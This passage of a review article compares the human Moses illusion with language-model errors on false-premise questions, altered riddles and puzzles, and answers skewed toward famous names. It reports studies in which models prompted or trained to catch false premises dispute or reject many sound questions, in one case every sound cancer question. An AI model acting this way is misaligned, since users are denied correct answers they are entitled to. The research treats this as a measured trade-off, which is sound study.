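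Some of the new questions may also have been easier. Whales have no gills, so the question about where their gills are has no answer, and a model that tries to answer it has to invent something. The question about Snoopy still has a good answer when he is described as a cat.

Finally, the two groups may have tested rather different versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it several times that winter, and Cai and colleagues ran their twelve experiments on versions from December 2022 to February 2023. Hagendorff and colleagues ran at least some of their tests after GPT-4 came out in March. To find out how much each difference contributes, someone would have to give one model both sets of questions under both sets of instructions.

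So far, the two studies offer only limited support for the predictions. Hagendorff and colleagues did not compare close and distant substitutes, and the small effect of closeness that Cai and colleagues found depends on a few well-known sentences. Hagendorff and colleagues found a large benefit from warnings but did not look for false objections. Cai and colleagues did look for them, but they warned both models throughout, so they had no unwarned condition for comparison. Their result does show that a model may still fail to object after a warning, even one with an example.

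### Whether larger models lose other illusions

OpenAI's early models became more prone to semantic illusions as they grew, then less prone after chat training. Model size also affects other language illusions, but not all in the same way. Paape (2026), in *What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions*, studied two of them in Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same text. In "The shareholders that no executives misled have ever filed a suit", the word "ever" needs a negative word that governs it, and "no" is in the wrong part of the sentence, but readers often miss this. Most of the smaller Pythia models made a similar mistake, which weakened with size and disappeared in the largest model, with 12 billion parameters. In the depth-charge illusion, people accept "No detail is too small to be missed", although the logical ending is "noticed".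 Larger Pythia models favoured endings like "missed" more strongly, with a possible reversal at 12 billion parameters. Paape suggests that they may have learned the illogical version as a fixed expression. Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, tested four older models, including GPT-3, and found none that behaved consistently like people. If Paape is right, size helps when a model has to learn a rule and can hurt when it learns a common but wrong pattern. The Moses illusion might depend on either kind of learning, and Pythia models have had no chat training, so these results don't show how a larger assistant would respond to it.

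### Reasoning models and false claims

By 2025 many models could write out a chain of reasoning before they answered. This ought to help them catch errors they would otherwise overlook, because they can restate the question and compare it with what they have learned. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested the same models with reasoning switched on and with it off or at its lowest setting. They turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five prompts that took the claim for granted to increasing degrees, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. Another language model classified each response as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral.

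These prompts contain whole claims instead of a swapped name, so they are further from the Moses question than the Snoopy sentences. But the model can make the same mistake of accepting something false that the user takes for granted. The table gives the share of false claims that each model disputed and the share of true claims that it affirmed, averaged over the five strengths.

| Model | False claims disputed, little or no reasoning | False claims disputed, with reasoning | True claims affirmed, little or no reasoning | True claims affirmed, with reasoning |
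|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1% | 58.1% | 64.2% | 75.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7% | 67.2% | 76.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3% | 68.3% | 74.3% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6% | 73.2% | 70.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 73.7% | 87.2% | 86.2% |

Reasoning helped every model to dispute false claims, but the models still failed to dispute 26% to 42% of them. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash also improved on true claims, so they became better at telling the two apart. Qwen 3 8B disputed 12.5 points more of the false claims but affirmed 7 points fewer of the true ones, so its gain seems partly due to being less willing to accept claims in general. Neutral responses count against a model on both true and false claims, so d′ can't be calculated exactly from these figures.

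The wording of the prompt mattered a good deal. When the user demanded an article with evidence, the reasoning models failed to challenge 37% to 70% of the false claims. The facts and the claim stay the same however strongly the prompt is worded, so ignorance can't explain the additional errors, and neither can a closer match between the claim and what the model has stored.

Reder and Kusbit had good evidence against the idea that people notice that Moses is the wrong name and politely ignore the error. Something like politeness is much harder to rule out for language models. However, the strongest prompts ask the model to write in support of a claim, so a model that complies is partly just following instructions.

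Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them the written reasoning expressed some doubt, and most of these then introduced small factual errors that later steps built on. In 43% the model selected or distorted the evidence in favour of the claim. Similarly to the models that expressed doubt, people in Beucler and colleagues' experiments were less confident when they missed an impostor than when they answered a sound question correctly. In both cases the problem registered in some way but did not prevent the wrong answer.

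### Missing facts and usable ones

A question can also be defective because it leaves out information needed to answer it. Models notice such omissions more readily than invented facts they can use. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added a premise with no basis in the problem to each of a set of arithmetic word problems. In one example, the question asked for a total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio", and a model replied that it could not work out the total because the problem contained no financial information. When the premise was instead that Jones sells each item for $3, the same model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42.

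Madiraju compared usable premises, like the price, with useless ones, like the birthplace, in four models of 2 to 26 billion parameters, with 150 questions in each condition. All four models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to respond that the question had no answer when the premise was usable. For premises about a person in the problem, the rate fell from 85% with useless premises to 55% with usable ones in the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B, and from 91% to 79% in the largest, Gemma-4-26B.

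This doesn't make 42 a mistake. The premises were unsupported, but Madiraju had not shown them to be false, and nobody had told the models to reject them. A person who hears "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" would also treat the price as part of the exercise.

In another experiment, Madiraju deleted or changed one number in a worked solution and had Gemma-4-E2B continue it. The changed number is closer to a real impostor, because it is wrong and the model could check it against the problem. When the number came late in the solution, the model reached the right answer 98% of the time after a deletion, but only 35% of the time after a change. Across all positions, it pointed out only about a third of the changed numbers.

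Madiraju did not find the same pattern when the models judged finished solutions instead of producing them. When asked whether the answer followed, the three smaller models seldom objected to solutions with an invented fact or to those with a missing step, and the two rates were about equal. Only Gemma-4-26B treated the two differently, and in the opposite direction. It objected to 29% of solutions with an invented fact and 5% of those with a missing step. Passing a solution with a missing step is defensible, because a judge can often fill in the step itself.

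Like the question about the $3 price, the Moses question leaves nothing out, and the usual answer fits it. A model that checks only whether it has enough information to answer will say "two", just as it will name *Peanuts* when a question calls Snoopy a cat. It should more often notice a problem with a question about the gills of whales, because it has no true fact to supply. That could be partly why ChatGPT did so much better on the questions of Hagendorff and colleagues, although nobody has sorted their 50 questions by whether the model has such a fact.

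### The cost of rejecting more questions

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to look for false premises, as Hagendorff and colleagues did with davinci-003. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, added the condition missing from their test. He used CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. About a quarter of the questions rest on a false presupposition. Wagner gave 120 of these and 120 sound ones to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with and without an instruction to point out any false assumption.

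Without the instruction, neither model explicitly challenged any question. With it, Llama challenged 74% of the false premises and 57% of the sound questions, while Qwen challenged 76% and 78%. In reply to one sound question, a model wrongly said that Neosporin is not an antibiotic.

With the instruction, Llama's d′ was therefore 0.47, and Qwen's was −0.07, no better than guessing. The instruction had moved the criterion from never objecting to objecting most of the time, in models with little or no sensitivity. Even when the models objected to a false premise, they often misidentified the problem. An automatic comparison with the reference corrections confirmed correct challenges to only 47% of the false premises for Llama and 61% for Qwen.

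Wagner then trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a question had a false premise, and gave the instruction only for the 35% of questions that the classifier rated most likely to have one. Llama challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions, raising d′ to 0.88. The model's internal activity evidently contains some information about false premises that the instruction alone does not lead it to use.

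These models are small, and a stronger one might follow the same instruction more selectively. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) compared many methods of catching false premises on five models, the strongest of which was Gemini 3 Flash. One of their four question sets, Syn-QA², comes close to an impostor test. It pairs sound questions based on Wikidata facts with altered versions in which one entity is swapped for another. One altered question asks in which year Anne Frank gave birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe. Anne Frank is about as weak an impostor as Nixon, since Goethe died almost a century before she was born.

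The table gives Gemini 3 Flash's results on 300 altered and 300 sound questions from this set. H is the share of altered questions for which the model clearly identified the claim as false, and F is the share of sound questions that it disputed. Gemini 3 Flash also scored the answers, and Wang and colleagues checked its scores against those of three graduate students. d′ and c are calculated from H and F.

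| Method | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.76 | 0.08 | 2.11 | 0.35 |
| Question alone, with web search | 0.89 | 0.09 | 2.57 | 0.06 |
| List the assumptions, then check each one | 0.93 | 0.27 | 2.09 | −0.43 |
| Prompt tuned on altered and sound questions | 0.94 | 0.28 | 2.14 | −0.49 |
| Prompt tuned on altered questions only | 0.95 | 0.35 | 2.03 | −0.63 |
| First decide whether any assumption is false | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1.17 | −0.59 |

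The tuned prompts came from a program that had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions and kept the versions that scored best. They raised detection from 76% to about 95% but left sensitivity (d′) unchanged. Listing assumptions and checking them one by one also raised detection without changing d′. These methods made Gemini more likely to object but no better at telling when it should. Asking it first for a verdict on the whole question lowered sensitivity.

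Only web search clearly improved sensitivity, and it did so only on this set of questions. It made almost no difference on the other three sets. Many questions in this set are about obscure people and works, so the search probably supplied facts that the model did not have rather than reducing the illusion.

The trade-off was worse on questions about cancer. Given the question alone, Gemini 3 Flash corrected 29% of the false premises and disputed none of the sound questions. The prompt tuned on false premises raised these figures to 97% and 75%. When the model first had to decide whether any assumption was false, it caught 92% of the false premises but disputed 95% of the sound questions, so an objection was no longer a sign of a real error.

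Training can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on cancer questions with false premises, mixed with sound questions from school science. Afterwards it caught 89% of the false premises about cancer but also rejected every sound question about cancer. Its training included no sound questions about cancer, so it could score well by treating any mention of cancer as a sign of error. A version trained on both kinds of question from the Reddit forum was less prone to reject sound questions, but it also caught slightly fewer false premises than before.

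To find out where the methods go wrong, Wang and colleagues gave the models one assumption at a time and asked whether it was true. Even with web search, Gemini 3 Flash called 69% of the true assumptions about cancer false, compared with 24% of those in Syn-QA². They conclude that models reject what they cannot confirm. People in the Moses experiments make the opposite error and accept details they should reject.

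More elaborate instructions do not necessarily help either. Madiraju had Gemma-4-E2B label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject before it replied. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected also fell, from 30% to 5%. This was a test of one prompt on one small model, so other versions might do better.

How much the false objections matter depends on how often users ask questions with false premises. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from a public collection of chats with language models and found a false premise in about 13. Suppose Gemini 3 Flash answers 1,000 questions, 130 of them with a false premise, and performs as it did on Syn-QA². Asked directly, it would correct about 99 of the 130 false premises and dispute about 70 of the 870 sound questions. With the prompt tuned on altered questions,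 it would correct about 25 more false premises and dispute about 235 more sound questions. The balance could be different in medicine or law, where people who lack the background may ask questions with false premises more often and an uncorrected one can do more harm.

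## Riddles changed so that the famous answer is wrong

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The explanation is that Friday is his horse. If he leaves on Monday instead, there is nothing to explain, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still replies that Friday is a horse has answered the famous riddle instead of the new one.

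The altered riddle contains nothing false, unlike the Moses question, which contains a false name that the answerer should reject. The answerer should accept that the cowboy left on Monday, but instead replaces the whole question with a familiar one from memory. This makes the riddle more like the question about Elvis Perkins.

### Thirty riddles without their tricks

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. The cowboy in their test stays one night, arriving on Sunday and leaving on either Sunday or Monday. In another of the original riddles, three girls share one umbrella and stay dry because it isn't raining. In the altered version, it is raining and they have three umbrellas.

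The researchers asked nine models each question ten times, and none of the models used an extended reasoning mode. They also had 100 adults at Princeton University answer three original and three altered riddles each, on paper and with no time limit. They classified every reply as either a trick answer, such as one that relied on wordplay or a hidden name, or a literal one.

| | Originals correct | Altered correct | Trick answers to originals | Trick answers to altered | d′ | c |
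|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 82.7% | 49.7% | 0.95 | −0.47 |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 63.3% | 11.6% | 1.54 | 0.43 |

Here d′ and c are calculated from the shares of trick answers, so a positive c means being reluctant to give a trick answer. People were better at telling the original riddles from the altered ones, and they preferred literal answers. The models leaned towards trick answers, which made up 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles. The values of d′ and c are approximate because they combine nine rather different models and because a few of the original riddles have literal answers.

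Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86.0% of the altered riddles right, far more than the next best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 57.4%. GPT-5.4 got 43.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 got 34.6%.

These averages show that people and models err in opposite directions, but not whether the altered riddles that fool models also fool people. Fascendini and colleagues did not compare people and models riddle by riddle, and such a comparison would be imprecise because only about ten people answered each altered riddle. Some altered riddles are also strange. Someone asked what to call a fly with wings might reasonably suspect a joke, so a joking answer doesn't prove that they misread the question.

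To test whether the models had memorized the original riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40% of each one and asked them to continue it word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But Gemini had memorized as many riddles as Claude and still solved most of the altered ones, so memorizing a riddle doesn't always lead a model to give the famous answer to the altered version.

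### Puzzles made easy

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known logic puzzles trivial with very small edits. One is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The chameleons can never all become the same colour, but proving this takes some mathematics. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one, and then all are maroon.

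All ten models did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, and o3, which did best on the easy puzzles, fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. In 40 of its 97 answers to the easy puzzles, Gemini 1.5 Pro got the wrong result and repeated the original puzzle's solution almost exactly.

For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also rewrote the easy version as a new story, for example with football fans in place of chameleons. This is a rough knowledge check, because the logic is the same but the wording is no longer familiar.

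| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better with the new story, by 5 to 19 percentage points, so at least some of the errors occurred when a model had the knowledge it needed but didn't use it. But GPT-4o still failed almost half of the easy puzzles with the new story. Either it found them difficult for some other reason, or the new story was still too close to the old one. The drop in scores from the original puzzles to the easy versions therefore probably overstates the effect of familiar wording.

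*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. It reports near-perfect scores on the originals. On the altered versions, the six commercial models scored between 30% (GPT-4o) and 60% (o3), and five open models scored between 22% and 50%.

One of these puzzles has an ant on each corner of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random, and the chance that two of them collide is 3/4. In the altered version, they all "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. One model explained that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", so it had noticed the odd wording and corrected it.

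In another puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fire, a room of gunmen and a room of lions. In the usual version, the lions have not eaten for three years, so they must be dead and their room is safe. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed the three years to three days. Models from the same three companies still chose the lions, with the explanation that three days without food would kill the animals or leave them too weak to attack.

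But some of the expected answers are doubtful. The answer given for the lion puzzle is the room with the raging fires, because the fires are in a fireplace. In another puzzle, a dog crosses a river without wetting its fur, and the expected explanation is that the dog is bald. A model that gets such a puzzle wrong may not have confused it with a famous one.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar problem with simpler material. Leading models scored about 60% lower on Chinese school problems after a small change to one condition.

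### Longer reasoning can help or hurt

A model that writes out its reasoning has more chances to detect that a puzzle has changed. In the tests by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, the reasoning model o3 solved 48 altered puzzles that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. The two models also differ in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared models with extended reasoning switched on and off, using 80 simplified puzzles. One is based on Fibonacci's rabbit problem, in which the number of rabbits grows according to the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number stays the same. A reasoning model rejected this reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile and returned to the Fibonacci sequence.

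The last column of the table shows how often another model judged that the early part of the reasoning contained something similar to the correct solution.

| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on | Early reasoning on the right track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 97.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 94.1% |

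Reasoning made three of the four models much worse and left Gemini 2.5 Flash about the same. The two Qwen models nearly always started with something like the right idea but usually ended with the wrong answer. The judge's standard was loose, though, so an idea marked "on the right track" may sometimes have only slightly resembled the right one.

Jang and colleagues give no scores for the original puzzles, but they do for competition mathematics problems to which they added unusual conditions. Qwen3-32B solved 73% of the original problems and 30% of the altered ones. Cutting its reasoning short raised its score on the altered problems to 51% but lowered its score on the originals to 29%, so less reasoning is hardly a general remedy. More reasoning also helped in one case, raising o4-mini's score on a second set of altered problems from 27% to 39%.

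Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, found that Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate as they reasoned for longer about simple questions that resembled famous paradoxes. One question mentions a room of people, gives the chance that two share a birthday, and then asks only how many rooms there are. The models often named the paradox and then tried to apply its solution.

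Some evidence from newer models points the other way. In the standard Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing one, and the contestant should then switch doors. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) changes the problem so that the contestant should stay, but several models still recommended switching. Models without active step-by-step reasoning did worst across all the study's altered problems.

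So reasoning can help a model notice the change, but it can also lead the model to explain the change away. Which of these happens may depend on whether the model treats the user's wording as intended. Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it should follow the text as written. The best version of this hint raised the model's score on the altered competition problems from 30% to 43%, without lowering its score on the originals.

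The hint is almost the opposite of the warnings that help with false presuppositions. An altered riddle has to be answered as written, but a model warned about false assumptions in the question might treat "infertile" as the mistake.

### How far this is the Moses illusion

Partial match would explain many of these errors. The chameleon puzzle differs from its original by a single number, and everything else in it cues the stored solution. If partial match is the cause, a closer overall fit should produce more errors, and two results are consistent with this. Models did better when Malek and colleagues replaced the familiar story, and o3 did better on the false paradoxes when Gema and colleagues added unrelated puzzles that made the paradox harder to recognise.

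But a memorised puzzle may well mislead a model more than a related name does. The name "Moses" does not suggest a new answer, whereas a famous riddle has its own answer and often an explanation, which may have appeared with it many times in the training data. This idea fits the finding that models did worse on altered riddles when they remembered the originals better. Testing it properly would require giving the same models both kinds of question.

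A familiar method can also mislead models, just as a familiar text can. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) tested models on puzzles about who knows what, such as one in which children use what the others do to work out whether their own faces are muddy. Most models could still solve the standard puzzles when the story changed to a safety inspection or a singing contest. They had more trouble when the characters' situations changed and the puzzle required new reasoning.

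Partial match does not explain cases in which a model notices a change and overrides it. The model that changed "clockwise" to "a direction" had found the mismatch and treated it as the user's mistake, which would have been helpful if the user had made a typing error. People had to overlook errors in much the same way in Reder and Kusbit's gist task. Some of these failures are therefore wrong guesses about what the user wants, and only those in which the model misses the change closely resemble the Moses illusion.

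### Where people and models part

People often miss "Moses", but they got four out of five altered riddles right. They may have avoided the models' error because they did not know the original riddles. Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle, while the models had memorized many of them. Someone who has heard the original riddle about the cowboy's horse might give the same answer when the cowboy leaves on Monday. A fairer test would teach people the original riddles first and then give them the altered ones.

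In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared people and models on altered versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. In one kind of problem, the number of infected people doubles every day. The altered version uses a fixed daily increase, which is easier to calculate. The average score of five models fell from 86.8% to 12.5%, mostly because they still treated the growth as exponential. People did better on the altered version, but the human group was only five researchers from the same laboratory.

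This difference is useful to someone checking a model's answers. A reader who takes the question literally, as most of the Princeton participants did, should be surprised to find a horse in the answer. But a reader checking an answer to the Moses question is likely to miss the same substitution as the model.

A second model may be a less reliable check than a person. *Puzzling-Bench* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 255 genuine puzzles, and the models tended to fail on the same ones. The best, GPT-6.1, solved 74.8%, and all nine failed the same 17 puzzles. Some of this overlap must come from the difficulty of the puzzles, and altered riddles are not difficult in that way. But if models have learned the same famous riddles, they may also give the same wrong answers to the altered ones. A human reviewer who has never heard the original would have an advantage over one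 who knows it well.

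## Wrong answers that are better known than the right one

An altered riddle can lead a model to give the answer to a more famous question. But models also give wrong names in response to unaltered questions, as GPT-4 did when it chose "Presley" instead of "Perkins". A common explanation is that the wrong name is better known and so appeared more often in the training data. To test this, researchers need many wrong answers and an estimate of how well known those answers would be if fame did not affect which answers models gave.

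### How often leading models are wrong

In the relevant tests, models answer from memory without searching the web. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It declined to answer the other 9% or so, or answered them only partially.

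Error rates have fallen quickly. On an older set of questions, the same calculation gives 37% for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 and 24% for Claude Fable 5.1 later in the year. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, but this lowered most models' scores, so it can't explain the improvement. When the company launched the test in November 2025, even the best models were right only slightly more often than they were wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

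A model can also avoid errors by declining to answer, so Artificial Analysis reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. The rate is about 57% for Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%. It can't know most of the facts, so it presumably declines most of the questions. Anthropic describes a similar trade-off between two of its models. Claude Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more wrong answers. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 surprisingly often stated an answer confidently when it was unsure.

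These figures don't distinguish between kinds of wrong answer. If the question is who directed a film, the film's producer, a more famous director and an invented name all count as equally wrong. No one seems to have sorted the current leading models' errors by how they relate to the right answer, so the evidence comes from older and weaker models.

### Films, songs and basketball players

Ni and colleagues collected thousands of wrong answers to study confident errors. They asked who directed 10,964 films, who performed 2,157 songs and in which city 13,309 basketball players were born. They tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Whenever a model was wrong, they compared how prominent its answer and the right answer were, and how closely each was associated with the film, song or player in the question.

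They report that, for ChatGPT, the wrong answer was more prominent in about 40% to 70% of cases and more closely associated in 20% to 40%. The table shows the lowest and highest figures among the five open models.

| Question | Correct answers | Wrong answer more prominent | Wrong answer more associated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed the film? | 21–72% | 48–64% | 5–10% |
| Who performed the song? | 12–36% | 44–60% | 9–16% |
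| Where was the player born? | 4–13% | 69–79% | 33–47% |

For films and songs, the wrong answer was more prominent than the right one only about half the time, and it was seldom more closely associated. Ni and colleagues write that in most errors the wrong answer was more prominent, more closely associated, or both, but for Qwen2.5-14B this was true of 49% of film errors and 46% of song errors.

ChatGPT's wrong directors were usually less famous than the right ones, with a median of 5 linked Wikipedia pages in different languages compared with 21. Part of this gap may exist because Ni and colleagues, in at least some of their analyses, gave a prominence of zero to any name they could not find, which would include directors that ChatGPT had made up. ChatGPT's wrong performers were slightly better known than the right ones (39 pages compared with 31.5), and its wrong cities were much better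 known (186 compared with 75).

### What random answers would look like

Whether 60% is high depends on how often a wrong answer would be more prominent than the right one if fame had no influence, and Ni and colleagues don't report that baseline.

A model can hardly name directors who barely appear in its training data, so its wrong answers would be more prominent than the average director even if it picked at random from the names it could produce. Comparing its answers with random picks from every film director in Wikidata ignores this. Most of those directors are obscure, so a random pick would rarely be better known than the right answer, and even 48% would be high by that standard.

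A fairer list would contain the right answers to all the questions, with each name listed once for every question it answers. If models missed questions at random, a name drawn at random from this list would be more prominent than the right answer at most half the time, because both would come from the same list. But models tend to miss questions with obscure answers, which makes this happen more often. The performers that ChatGPT failed to name had a median of 31.5 linked pages, compared with 64 for those it got right.

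The model's accuracy sets an upper limit on this baseline. Let a be the share of questions that the model answers correctly. With probability 1 − a, the random name comes from a question that the model missed, and it is then more prominent than the right answer at most half the time. With probability a, it comes from a question that the model got right, and it could be more prominent every time. The share of random names that are more prominent than the right answer therefore cannot exceed

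(1 − a)/2 + a = (1 + a)/2

For birthplaces, this limit is between 52% and 57%, depending on the model, and all five open models are far above it, at 69% to 79%, so they evidently favoured well-known cities. No model exceeds its limit for films, and only Qwen2.5-7B does for songs, with 60% against a limit of 56%. Drawing names from the list at random could therefore produce most of the film and song figures. Fame may still have influenced some of these answers, since the true baseline could be well below the limit.

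Even the result for birthplaces doesn't show that the model gave a famous city in place of one it knew. More players come from large cities, so a large city is a sensible guess for anyone who doesn't know the answer, and many people would probably guess the same one. ChatGPT's 8,667 wrong birthplaces included only about 1,150 different cities, or 13 for every 100 errors, compared with 79 different names for every 100 wrong directors. The open models got at most 13% of the birthplaces right, and Ni and colleagues did not separately check what the models knew. Most of these errors are probably guesses by models that didn't know the answer, which makes them different from the Moses illusion.

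### Association may matter more than fame

Association needs a different baseline from prominence. Texts usually mention a film together with its director more often than with almost anyone else, so a director picked at random would rarely be more strongly associated with it. Even the low figures of 5% to 16% for films and songs are therefore probably far above chance. They are also better evidence of near-miss substitution than the figures for prominence, because they suggest that a model sometimes names someone with a real connection to the film, such as its producer.

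Most errors did not fit this pattern. For films and songs, the median wrong answer from each open model appeared with the subject of the question in no more than one Wikipedia document. The comparison means less for birthplaces, because few documents mention the player together with even the right city, so a large city that many documents mention could easily appear with the player more often by chance.

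Ni and colleagues also tried to use these counts to predict whether an answer was right. The number of documents that mention both the subject and the model's answer predicted this correctly 88% of the time for films and 87% for songs, averaged over the six models, but only 62% for birthplaces. The probability that the models assigned to their own answers was less accurate for films and songs, at 82% and 81%. A weak association is therefore a useful warning sign for films and songs. It would be a poor one if most wrong answers were more closely associated with the question than the right ones.

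The strongly associated errors may still be the most troublesome, because models are more confident in them. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers, confidence rose with association (rank correlation 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, after controlling for prominence and for how well known the film or song was) but not with prominence. In the open models, prominence correlated modestly and positively with confidence for films (0.19 to 0.31). Prominence alone therefore explains these errors rather poorly, and it did not explain models' errors between paired scientists either.

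### How one fact can overshadow another

Ni and colleagues could only observe models that were already trained. To test whether frequency causes errors, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained models on text in which they controlled how often each fact appeared (*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, 2025).

They propose that a frequent fact can suppress a rarer one with similar wording. Suppose a model's training text contains "Happy New Year" many times and "Happy Groundhog Day" only a few times. Both phrases begin with "Happy", and the next word determines how they end. If the model learns that "Happy" generally leads to "Year" and gives too little weight to "Groundhog", it will write "Happy Groundhog Year", even though all the text it learned from was correct. In a more realistic example, a model asked to name a famous singer in North Korea answered "Kim Jong Un" because "North Korea" had overshadowed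 "singer".

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues divide two probabilities:

R = p(frequent answer | wording of the rare fact) / p(frequent answer | wording of the frequent fact)

The numerator is the rate of errors such as "Happy Groundhog Year", and the denominator is how reliably the model has learned "Happy New Year". Zhang and colleagues then varied three quantities:

- P, relative popularity, is the number of training statements with the frequent fact divided by the number with the rare one.
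- L, relative length, is the length of the shared and distinctive words together, divided by the length of the distinctive words alone. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has six shared words and one distinctive word, "singer", so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7.
- S is the size of the model, measured by its number of parameters.

When they changed one quantity and kept the other two fixed, R rose roughly in a straight line with its logarithm:

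R(P) = α log(P/P₀)

R(L) = β log(L/L₀)

R(S) = γ log(S/S₀)

The constants α, β and γ determine how steeply R rises, and P₀, L₀ and S₀ are the points where each line reaches zero.

In the main experiments, the "facts" were sequences of random tokens, so the models could not have known them beforehand. Zhang and colleagues varied P from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100, and used models ranging in size from 160 million parameters up. These experiments are much better evidence of causation than Wikipedia counts, because the researchers set the frequencies themselves.

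They also trained existing models on sentences about made-up events. In one sample, five events take place in Dubai and one in Istanbul, and all six statements begin with the same question about where the event took place. The model tends to answer "Dubai" for the Istanbul event too.

In an example with invented constants, α is 0.15, P₀ is 1, and the logarithms are natural. With five Dubai events for each Istanbul event, R is 0.15 × ln 5, or about 0.24. If the model answers "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai events, it will also answer "Dubai" for about 0.24 × 90%, or 22%, of the Istanbul events. This error rate rises to 31% at a ratio of 10 to 1 and 62% at 100 to 1. Each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount to the error rate, whether from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

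Zhang and colleagues used the lines from the random tokens to predict the errors on the made-up events and other tasks, including logic and arithmetic. On average, the predictions were off by 8% of the true rate, so a true rate of 50% might come out as 46% or 54%. That is accurate for such different material. But the training repeated the same small sets of statements 40 times, and it isn't clear that the lines would predict errors as well for ordinary training text, where a rare fact may appear only once or in many different wordings.

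The finding about size is surprising because newer models generally make fewer factual errors, but the two may be compatible. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same facts, whereas developers usually train larger models on more text and also change their training methods. A larger model might learn many more rare facts and still be more prone to overshadowing when two facts compete.

### Which words the model neglects

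Relative popularity in these formulas counts how often similar wording leads to one answer or the other, so it is closer to association than to fame. By this account, Presley's fame matters only because it produces so much text in which "Elvis" leads to his surname.

Overshadowing could also explain why a model asked who directed *Casablanca* might name either Alfred Hitchcock or the producer, Hal B. Wallis. It might name Hitchcock if it gave too little weight to the title, and Wallis if it gave too little weight to "directed". Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but a researcher could check which word least affects the model's answer.

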